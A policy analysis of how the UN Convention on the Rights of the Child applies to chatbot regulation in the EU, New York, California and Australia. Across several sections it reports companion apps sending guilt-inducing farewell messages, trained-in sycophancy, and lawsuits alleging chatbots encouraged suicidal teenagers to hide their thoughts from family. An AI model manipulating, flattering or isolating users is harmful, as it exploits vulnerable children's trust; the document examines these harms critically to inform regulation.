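Experiments can separate cause from correlation, but the best-known ones recruited adults. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. They found the effect each day among some participants they followed for a week, but that is too short to show whether people later saw less of their friends.

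*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, which randomly assigned 981 participants to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is the trial's most quoted result, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Participants randomly assigned to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than those with no set topic, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. If that also held for children, a rule that only stopped chatbots from discussing feelings could fail to address the cause of dependence.

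The evidence is strongest on the messages companion apps send when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that the app answered roughly two in five with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The experiments don't establish that the messages make anyone dependent, but they do establish that the messages keep adults talking, which is enough to justify removing them for children.

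A company could provide better evidence about teenagers by removing the chatbot's memory or its farewell messages for a random half of the 13- to 17-year-olds who already use its app. Six months later, it could compare the two groups' sleep, time with friends and use of the app. Companies already run such comparisons to find out what increases engagement. This experiment would remove a suspected risk, so it would be easier to defend ethically than one that introduced lonely children to a companion chatbot.

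### Attachment, dependence and the word "likely"

The main criticism of article 14 is that the Commission's draft does not make clear where attachment ends and dependence begins. A child may return to the same chatbot every day and find comfort in it without any obvious harm. Roeingh sees the grey area at the point where use turns into reliance, and mentions a chatbot that acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people.

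A workable definition would be reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that harms the child or displaces human relationships. A boy who talks to a chatbot every night would meet this definition if he had given up football with his friends to do so, but not if he still played every afternoon. Because this harm or displacement appears only after release, a regulator needs one test for the chatbot's design and another for its effects. Before release, the regulator can check for the behaviour that Roeingh describes. Afterwards, the provider can look for signs of harm, such as users who talk through the night or write that they have stopped seeing people.

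The word "likely" is as difficult as "dependence". Suppose 500,000 minors use an app and its design causes 2 per cent of them to withdraw from their friends. The design harms 10,000 children, even though it is unlikely to harm any particular child. Article 14 would achieve little if "likely" referred to the average user. Parliament and the Council could avoid this by making the test whether a design is likely to make a significant number of minors dependent, and by requiring providers to consider lonely and younger children separately.

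Companies may reasonably object that a general standard leaves them unsure which borderline designs are allowed. But that doesn't justify keeping chatbot farewells that make users feel guilty for leaving, which almost any version of the standard would prohibit. The law could ban a few specific features of this kind and keep the general standard for designs that nobody has thought of yet. The Commission has already drafted article 9, on social media and video platforms, in much this way. It combines a general duty to avoid encouraging compulsive use with examples such as autoplay and rewards for posting.

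### A lonely 14-year-old and yesterday's conversation

The rule on memory shows how a measure against dependence can conflict with a child's safety. Suppose a 14-year-old boy has nobody to eat lunch with. On Monday night he tells a chatbot that nobody would notice if he disappeared. On Tuesday evening he opens the app again and asks for a convincing excuse to miss school for the rest of the week.

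A chatbot with full memory can connect the two messages. It can ask how he is before it writes anything, and suggest he contact a helpline or an aunt he has mentioned. But the same memory lets it greet him by saying how much it missed him, and bring up his lonely lunches to keep him talking. The Commission justifies its rule in recital 32 of the proposal's preamble on the grounds that lasting memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

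A chatbot with no memory would simply write him a good excuse, helping him avoid other people for three days right after he had said that nobody would miss him.

Article 14 therefore makes an exception for safety, and much depends on how providers apply it. A provider could store a short note instead of the conversation. The note would record that the user may have expressed suicidal thoughts on Monday, how serious they seemed and what help the chatbot offered. On Tuesday, it would prompt the chatbot to ask about his safety and treat the request for an excuse with care. The note would leave out the lunches, and the parts of the system that set the chatbot's tone or send notifications would have no access to it. The company would delete it after perhaps 30 days unless he said something similar again.

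Even this modest version requires the system to analyse every conversation to decide which ones need a note, and it will make mistakes. If the boy was quoting a song, the chatbot may question him about suicide for a month, so he should be able to see the note and correct it. Companies could also use the exception too broadly. Loneliness is a risk factor for suicide, so a company could claim that everything a lonely child says is relevant to safety. It would then keep the most information about the children who are most likely to become dependent. To prevent this, the final law could limit the exception to signs of serious danger and forbid any other use of the information.

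The rule also depends on when one conversation ends and the next begins. A company that kept a single thread open for months might argue that it never used an earlier conversation. The Addictive Design Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, avoids this problem. Its list of potentially addictive features includes both the use of personal information from earlier conversations and conversations that last more than two hours, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026).

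Finally, "by default" could mean either that the restriction applies until the user proves they are an adult, or that a minor or a parent may switch memory on. In the second case, the rule only sets a protective default, and an app could ask the boy every evening whether he would like his chatbot friend to remember him. A better approach would let a 17-year-old decide for herself after a plain explanation, require a parent's agreement for a younger child, and forbid the app to keep asking.

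### Model training, testing and useful tools

Roeingh's second criticism is that article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models. Developers commonly adjust a language model according to people's ratings of its replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A chatbot may therefore agree with nearly everything a child writes, even though nobody decided it should. The maker of a companion app can tell the program never to say it misses the child, but has much less control over a tendency that another company trained into the model.

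Article 14 covers a system's behaviour whatever its cause, so the app maker would have to find a less agreeable model or stay out of the European market for minors. This would put pressure on model developers if several of them were competing for the app maker's business. A small firm that depends on one supplier has little influence, so a direct duty on the model's developer would be more effective in that case.

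In February 2026 a group of children's organisations wrote to Parliament about the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. They asked it to prevent companies from using children's data to train AI systems (Eurochild, 2026). The KIDS Act's memory rule restricts only what a chatbot may recall when it talks to the same child again. This helps against attachment, but if the company could still train its next model on what the child wrote, the question of commercial exploitation under article 36 of the Convention would remain.

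Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the proposal reverses the burden of proof, so that platforms must show they are safe by design. How far that holds for chatbots depends on who checks the proof, and under article 14 the provider assesses its own risks. Snap's first four assessments of My AI show how poor self-assessment can be. *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, supports including chatbots but calls for protections that are clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, had made a similar point earlier in Tech Policy Press, where she contrasted the strict rules for medical devices and toys with the freedom to release chatbots that give psychological advice.

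The opposite criticism is that laws of this kind deprive children of something useful. In the French survey, 89 per cent of the young people who were familiar with generative AI named at least one benefit. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against copying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media laws. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms, but was writing about American bills, for a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology.

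Much of article 14 is a targeted safeguard in this sense, but the memory rule is not, because it also applies to general chatbots. A girl who uses one to practise algebra would have to explain every evening which mistakes she made the day before. A chatbot that remembered them would teach her better, but the exception for safety doesn't help her. The Commission could answer that no company can reliably separate schoolwork from secrets, since children mix the two in the same conversation. But a company could record which types of problem she gets wrong without keeping anything else she wrote. An exception for such records would reduce privacy only slightly and would serve the aim of education in article 29 of the Convention.

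Ambrose's reliance on parents is less convincing. French parents underestimated how often their younger children used AI. Only 32 per cent felt they had enough support to help them with it, and 42 per cent said they had none. The Commission's rule for children under 13 is open to the same objection, because it depends on a parent who understands the product well enough to decide.

### Testing the proposal against the Convention

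Article 14 of the KIDS Act is the most direct attempt in EU law to apply the right to development to chatbots. It is well targeted because it covers manipulative relationships but not ordinary influence, much like the narrower reading of paragraph 62 of general comment No. 25.

The proposal accounts less well for children's evolving capacities. Parents control access for children under 13, but the duties in its article 14 are the same for a 13-year-old as for a 17-year-old. The same design may affect them very differently, as Roeingh notes about 10- and 17-year-olds. A uniform rule is easier to justify for the farewell message, which neither of them needs, than for memory. A 17-year-old may have good reasons to want a program that remembers her, and articles 12 and 16 of the Convention give weight to her opinion and her privacy.

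The Commission consulted children before it made the proposal, and EU Child Participation's *EU Kids Act* page invited them to comment on it. This satisfies part of article 12 if their answers have some effect on the text. It would be good to ask them about chatbot memory, because a child can say better than an adult whether it is worse to repeat a painful story or to have a company keep it.

If Parliament and the Council adopt a weak definition of dependence, a uniform European law might prevent a member state from passing stricter rules for AI companions, even though the state would still have a duty under the Convention to protect children. The Committee will review each state separately and can't review the EU, so governments should settle in the negotiations how much freedom they keep to pass stricter rules.

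## New York and California: chatbot laws in a country that has not ratified the Convention

The United States has no duties to children under the Convention, but New York has gone further than the UK or the EU in regulating how a chatbot may talk to a child. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, which bans particular behaviour by chatbots, on 28 October 2026. Seven weeks earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed a law that will require companies to assess the risks to children and submit to outside audits. The parents of a boy who had died campaigned for both laws.

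### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* reports that she alleged he had fallen in love with one of the characters, and that its replies encouraged him when he was struggling with suicidal thoughts. The company argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, covered the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was at fault.

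Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), a sponsor of the later Californian bills, ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family and presented itself as the only one who could understand him. It mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

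Both companies changed their products before any court ordered them to. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, including alerts to parents when the system detects a teenager in acute distress. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. Lawmakers and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the changes.

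### What New York bans

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both houses passed it, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. It covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in writing or speech, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as to companion apps. The Act bans companies from offering twelve features to under-18s. Some of the definitions could also cover useful behaviour.

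| Barred features | Useful behaviour the wording might catch |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has feelings; deceiving minors about its being a machine | Playing Abraham Lincoln in a history exercise |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship or an authority figure's role; other simulated companionship that the attorney general bans by regulation | Acting as a tutor |
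| Personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy | Saying which of two poems is better |
| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | Asking a withdrawn boy how he is |
| Using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Remembering a nut allergy when suggesting a recipe |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement above safety; sexually explicit material | Answering a frank question about sex education |

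This law resolves more of the case of the hypothetical fifteen-year-old and her AI companion than the EU's proposal would. It prohibits the message urging her to stay, which is an emotional appeal, and probably also the program's habit of agreeing with nearly everything she writes, as sycophancy. It also bars the program from bringing up her parents' divorce the next day. New York's attorney general would not have to prove that any of these features was likely to make her dependent.

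New York's limit on memory is better than the EU's in one respect, because a girl's algebra mistakes are probably not "matters personal to the user", so a chatbot could remember them. But the limit has no exception for safety. When the lonely 14-year-old asks on Tuesday for an excuse to miss school, the chatbot may not use what he wrote on Monday about disappearing, and it may not ask him, unprompted, how he is feeling. An earlier New York law on AI companions, still in force, requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but a request for an excuse doesn't express any. Many young people could be in a similar position. In a RAND study cited in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026), 19.2 per cent of 12- to 21-year-olds had asked chatbots for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The attorney general can make rules to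 carry out the Act, but an exception in the Act itself would be safer.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Act also applies the same rules to everyone under 18. A rule against personal opinions may suit a six-year-old who believes all of a chatbot's answers, but a seventeen-year-old who wants a blunt opinion of her university essay has good reason to object. Under the Convention's principle of evolving capacities, a government would have to explain why both need the same rule.

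### Age checks and penalties

A company may offer the barred features only to users it has checked and found to be adults. If it checks nobody, it must remove the features for everyone. Users can declare without proof that they are under 18, but not that they are adults. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks are in force, the company must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it. If a 16-year-old fools a reasonable check and the company doesn't know the user is a minor, the company hasn't broken the law.

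The Act exempts internal business tools, customer service bots, and research or technical assistants that cannot respond on other topics. A program that teaches only mathematics might qualify for the last exemption, but a general chatbot that children use for homework does not.

The attorney general can ask a court to stop or prevent a violation and to award damages, restitution and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court may also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The Act doesn't specify whether a violation is a message, a conversation or a child. If a court counted each child as one violation, a company whose app flattered 1,000 children could owe up to $25 million in penalties. A company cannot escape liability through its terms of service, and courts can hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they designed their corporate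 structure to avoid liability.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal content, to tell minors that they are talking to AI and to keep sexually explicit material from them. Companies must also give minors a reminder every three hours, and users who can show injury have a limited right to sue, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*. In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The vetoed bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm or violence. Newsom feared that it might in practice ban the products for all minors.

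SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is named after Adam Raine. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the legislature's digest, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces. Before a company releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, it must assess and document the risks to minors. Independent auditors will then check whether the company complies with the law, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. These provisions will replace the parts of SB 243 that apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor.

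The digest of the final law requires a risk assessment for a new or changed product. Early drafts required an annual assessment, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and some other summaries describe it as annual. An app that stays the same for two years may not need another assessment, although emotional dependence can take months to develop. Lawmakers also dropped a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, which would have come closer to safety by design.

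An auditor might well have caught the faults in Snap's first assessments of My AI. But the public won't see the Californian audits. The attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Earlier drafts would have sent every report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual summary. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with their auditors, but it falls short of paragraph 38 of general comment No. 25, in which the Committee recommends that States require companies to publish their impact assessments.

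The law will also limit the time minors spend with chatbots and require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Such alerts could endanger children with abusive parents. The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, deals with this problem better. It would allow an exception where there is a reasonable basis to believe that telling the parent is not in the child's best interest, and it would require companies to warn children in advance that their parents may receive alerts.

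OpenAI supported SB 1119 and, in a letter to Newsom, praised lawmakers for trying to preserve useful features, including "responsible uses of memory", which New York restricts much more tightly. Lawmakers amended the bill on 28 August, three days before the Assembly passed it. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that the amendments narrowed when families could sue. A child must now have suffered "actual harm" from a violation, and the final digest no longer mentions punitive damages.

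### What a harmed child can do

In paragraphs 43 to 49 of general comment No. 25, the Committee recommends that children harmed online have access to legal help, collective lawsuits, and complaint channels that are free, confidential and child-friendly. Remedies should stop continuing harm quickly and may include compensation and psychological care. Children should also learn, in language they understand, how to complain. The main American remedies meet these recommendations unevenly.

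| Remedy | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit under general law | A harmed child or the family | Slow, and usually comes after serious harm |
| Lawsuit under SB 1119 | A child with actual harm, a parent, or certain public prosecutors | The child must show that a violation caused the harm |
| Action by a state attorney general | The attorney general | The child has no control over the case |
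| New York's complaints website | Any member of the public | No duty to reply |

American courts are good at overcoming the difficulty of obtaining evidence, one of the obstacles the Committee describes in paragraph 43. A judge can order a company to hand over internal documents. Lawyers also often take such cases for a share of any compensation. But the Setzer case took 15 months to reach a settlement, and the Raines have already waited longer. Families may also have to disclose a child's most private conversations.

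An earlier draft of New York's law would have let individuals sue for damages, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The Act leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so a New York family would have to sue under general law, as the Raines did in California. The complaints website is a useful addition. The Act does not require it to be confidential or written in language a ten-year-old understands, but the attorney general could easily do both.

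Attorneys general don't always need a chatbot law to sue a chatbot company. On 14 October 2026, eight of them, from states including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, announced suits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults in breach of state consumer protection laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers and large identical passages. Such a suit can protect many children without requiring any of them to testify.

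The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is among those suing in San Francisco. The Committee recognises in paragraph 48 that children have particular difficulty getting a remedy from companies that operate globally. Lebanon has ratified the Convention but has little practical power over a Californian company, so the Habibs are seeking a remedy in the United States, the only UN member state that has not ratified it.

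### The First Amendment and article 13

Any challenge to these laws would probably rely on the First Amendment. It restricts American governments in much the same way as article 13 of the Convention restricts States parties, but it also protects chatbot companies. Companies have no rights under the Convention, so a government needs to justify only the restriction on the child.

If a chatbot's replies count as speech, New York's bans on opinions and flattery are restrictions based on content. American courts normally uphold such restrictions only if the State proves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court applied this test and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that minors have their own right to receive speech, and that the State's studies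 showed correlation at best. The evidence on teenagers and AI companions has the same weakness. Article 13 also requires a restriction to be necessary, for example to protect health, but the Committee accepts precautionary measures. A State party could therefore act on evidence that an American court might find too weak.

New York can argue that it is regulating the design of a product, as it might regulate a car seat. This argument works well for the memory rule, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot says, but less well for the ban on personal opinions, which a regulator can apply only by reading the chatbot's replies. Age checks are also legally uncertain. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites, but states have long been able to keep pornography from minors, and nobody has established that they can also keep a chatbot's flattery from them.

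Nobody appears to have challenged New York's chatbot law by early December 2026. On 13 November, the trade association NetChoice sued over a different New York law, which will require mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents the warnings as a script that the State forces on websites. A court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. California also requires companies to deliver a message, by reminding children that they are talking to AI. But that reminder states a plain fact, so it is easier to defend than a disputed health warning.

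Vague wording is a problem under both the US Constitution and the Convention. American judges can strike down a law if people can't tell what it prohibits. Article 13 of the Convention requires restrictions on expression to be "provided by law", which human rights lawyers take to mean that the law must be clear enough to follow. New York could reduce the risk by defining flattery, for instance as praise given regardless of the quality of the child's work.

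### The case against bans and age checks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, published Ambrose's report in August 2026, before either governor had signed. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and other tragedies show a clear need for regulation, but argues that age checks make companies collect even more personal data. Ambrose proposes instead that parents could choose to set a "child flag" once on a phone or computer, and that apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Ambrose also advises against time limits and against making a scapegoat of sycophancy. California's approach to age is fairly close to the child flag, since existing law there requires apps to request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store.

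*Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, says New York's bill was written with the attorney general and defends it as a ban on features that simulate companionship, which lets children keep the chatbot itself. James Steyer, who heads the group, calls these features "dangerous, and even deadly". The reply to Ambrose's child flag is that it protects only children whose parents switch it on. If ChatGPT did encourage Adam Raine to hide his thoughts from his family, a remedy that depends on parents noticing a problem would work least well for the children who most need it. New York's rules on deletion and anonymous checks also answer part of the privacy objection, although adults must still undergo a check to use an unrestricted chatbot.

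Ambrose is more persuasive about time limits and definitions. A simple time limit treats two hours of revision the same as two hours of confiding in a chatbot at midnight. The state's Business Council argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of the New York bill would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools. The Act does not require such a ban, but blocking every under-18 in New York may cost a company less than redesigning its chatbot for them. The state should watch for such blocking after January, because pupils with no tutor at home would lose the most.

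Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules. A federal law could replace it, and senators have proposed at least two, the CHATBOT Act and the SAFE KIDS Act, though Congress has passed neither. The CHATBOT Act would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications. The SAFE KIDS Act would treat every user as a child until the company had verified otherwise, require annual risk assessments that consider different ages and stages of development, and ban output designed to make a child rely primarily on a chatbot for emotional support.

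### What a duty under the Convention would add

New York could repeal its chatbot law next year without breaching the US Constitution. In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution gave a four-year-old boy no right to protection from his father's beatings, although county officials had received reports of the abuse. The Constitution mainly restrains the government, whereas the Convention also requires governments to protect children from harm by others. A State party to the Convention that repealed such a law would have to show that it still protected children adequately by other means.

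The Convention would also require lawmakers to listen to children. Maria Raine testified for the California bill, and her account deserved to be heard, but teenagers who use chatbots without coming to harm have interests too. Under article 12, New York would have to ask them, for example, whether they want a chatbot to remember what they told it last week, and give their answers due weight.

If the United States ratified the Convention, article 2 would not allow a child's protection to depend so heavily on where the child lives. A fifteen-year-old in New York City will have rights against manipulative design that a fifteen-year-old in New Jersey may lack, unless companies choose to apply New York's rules everywhere. The federal government would have to close that gap. It would also have to consider children who lose access to useful tools because a company finds it easier to exclude them.

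The two states mostly tell companies what to avoid. If the United States ratified the Convention, Articles 28 and 29 would also require it to provide education that develops each child's abilities. The US Constitution contains no right to education, although state constitutions provide for public schools. A State party that removed general chatbots from pupils' homework would need to consider what those pupils could use instead, and might pay for a tutoring program that complies with the new rules.

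The United States ratified two of the Convention's optional protocols in 2002, one on the sale and sexual exploitation of children and the other on children in armed conflict, so the Committee already reviews its record on those subjects. The Committee can therefore ask about AI-generated sexual images of children, but not about chatbots that foster emotional dependence. Ratifying the Convention itself would let the Committee review the rest of American policy on children. It would not necessarily give an American child a new right to sue, because the United States usually declares that human rights treaties are not directly enforceable in its courts.

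## Australia's age limits, and children's right to information and to be heard

New York will let a fifteen-year-old keep using a chatbot without some of its features, whereas Australia has, since 10 December 2025, required the main social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts at all. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report by Australia's online safety regulator, explains that the delay is meant to give children more time to develop digital skills and resilience before they face the risks of an account. The age limit doesn't cover chatbots, but Australia's experience is relevant to them because the European Parliament has asked for a similar threshold for AI companions.

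### Which Australian rules apply to chatbots

The Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, and a parent cannot consent on a child's behalf. The regulator considers the law to cover Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children can still watch YouTube without logging in.

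The Act defines these platforms by the interaction they allow between users. A conversation with ChatGPT or a companion app involves only one person, so the age limit doesn't apply. The limit affects AI only indirectly. A fifteen-year-old who loses her Snapchat account also loses its chatbot, My AI, but she can still download a separate one.

Chatbots fall under the Age-Restricted Material Codes, most of which took effect on 9 March 2026. A companion chatbot that can generate sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material must confirm that users are 18 or older before giving them access to that material, according to the regulator's release on Medianet. A company can avoid the age check by preventing its chatbot from producing such material. The company must also offer crisis and mental health information, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety report shows AI companions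 are putting children at risk*. A company that breaches a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

These codes restrict certain material but leave children free to use the chatbot. The hypothetical fifteen-year-old could keep her AI companion, and it could still urge her to stay whenever she tried to log off. Even the limits on content depend on companies knowing how old their users are. In March 2026 the regulator reviewed Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* reports that most of the services relied on the ages users declared.

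### What happened in the first year

Platforms told the regulator that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and over 300,000 more by early March. The total exceeds Australia's population of about two million children aged 10 to 15 because one child may have several accounts, including unused ones. Meta had reported more than 750,000 removals by August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*) and reported 1,536,000 on 6 December (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*). Meta attributes the increase to stronger enforcement, but a child who opens a new account after each removal may add to the total every time.

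Surveys of children give a better picture. The eSafety Commissioner's official evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share using the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the law still had one three months later.

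Most of them had got past the age limit easily. Half of those with accounts said that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1 per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or older. An age check had got their age wrong, according to 18.2 per cent. Only 10.9 per cent had help from a parent, and 7.4 per cent used a VPN, a tool that can disguise a user's location.

A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents had similar findings. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. Daily use rose among the older teenagers in the study, whom the law doesn't affect, but fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds. The law may therefore have prevented some growth in use among under-16s, although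 the sample is too small to be confident of this.

The official evaluation found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or wellbeing, or in how often they used AI chatbots. This is weak evidence that the age limit doesn't help, because only 13 per cent of the sample lost all their accounts. If losing them all improved children's wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, a respectable effect for a social policy, the average for the whole sample would rise by only about 0.04. The smallest significant change the evaluators reported in any average score was 0.09, so the survey could easily have missed a benefit of this size, or an equally large harm.

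One possible harm is that fewer parents know when their children use social media. Among parents whose children had used it in the previous four weeks, the share who were unaware of this rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent. A girl who is being bullied on an account she isn't supposed to have may be less willing to tell her parents. But the evaluators note that publicity before the law took effect may have made parents unusually well informed at the time of the first survey.

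The government blames the platforms. By October the regulator was preparing a Federal Court case over five services but had not yet filed it. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the government has doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and given the regulator power to demand internal documents and question staff. In November, Associated Press still gave the maximum as A$49.5 million.

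Other governments acted before the evidence was available. By June 2026, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye were advancing similar laws, according to Xinhua. Lennon had already named Malaysia and Canada in January. The EU's proposed limit is 15.

### The challenge in the High Court

Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, have challenged the law in Australia's highest court, which heard the cases in early November 2026. Both rely on the freedom of political communication that the court has found implied in the constitution. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government's lawyer called it a modest and justified curb on political expression. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

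Article 13 of the Convention protects much more than political debate. A twelve-year-old who wants to post videos of herself playing the guitar has a claim under Article 13, but would struggle to make one under the Australian constitution. Australia has ratified the Convention but has not made it part of domestic law, so the government could win in court and still have to justify the age limit to the Committee.

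Two 15-year-olds, Noah Jones and Macy Neyland, were originally plaintiffs. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that they left the case because they were concerned they might have to pay legal costs if it failed. The court therefore heard a case about children's freedom of expression in which no child was a party. The Committee's general comment No. 25 recommends legal help for children partly to prevent this kind of outcome.

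### How age assurance works, and how often it fails

An age limit depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The simplest method is to ask users their age, but the Australian regulator doesn't accept this as sufficient by itself. A company can also check an identity document, or infer age from behaviour. Meta uses AI to search posts and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. Facial age estimation uses software trained on photographs of people whose ages are known to estimate a user's age from their face. The company decides how high the estimate must be to pass.

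Wrong decisions are most frequent for people close to the age limit. Suppose the software is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, so about two thirds of its estimates are within two years of the person's true age. The table shows how often it would make the wrong decision under an age limit of 16.

| True age | If an estimate of 16 passes | If only an estimate of 18 passes |
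|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7% wrongly admitted | 1% wrongly admitted |
| 15 | 31% wrongly admitted | 7% wrongly admitted |
| 17 | 31% wrongly refused | 69% wrongly refused |
| 20 | 2% wrongly refused | 16% wrongly refused |

Requiring a higher estimated age keeps out more fifteen-year-olds, but it also turns away most seventeen-year-olds, whom the law allows to have accounts. They would then have to prove their age with a document or go without an account. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but no software can reliably tell whether a child turned sixteen yesterday or will turn sixteen tomorrow.

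Age checks are less effective when children can retry them, and the regulator found that some platforms had let under-16s repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over. If a fifteen-year-old has a 31 per cent chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, she has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The real figure would be lower because each attempt scans the same face, though a change in lighting might help her pass. In a commercial survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), only 31 per cent of children had ever had a face scan for age, but close to half of those said they had passed as over 16.

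Age assurance also reduces privacy for adults as well as children, because a company cannot identify the children without checking other people too. Australian law forbids platforms from requiring government identification as the only method, and requires them to destroy information collected for an age check once they have used it. These rules are sensible because stored documents can leak. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had handled for age-related appeals.

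A safer system would have an independent provider check the user's age and send the platform only a yes or no. Meta wants a single age signal from the operating system or app store. That would reduce the number of companies that collect evidence of age, although it would shift much of the work from Meta to Apple and Google. Keeping identity separate from conversation is especially important for chatbots, because teenagers are less likely to ask private questions if they have just shown the company their passports.

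### Two possible bans under article 13

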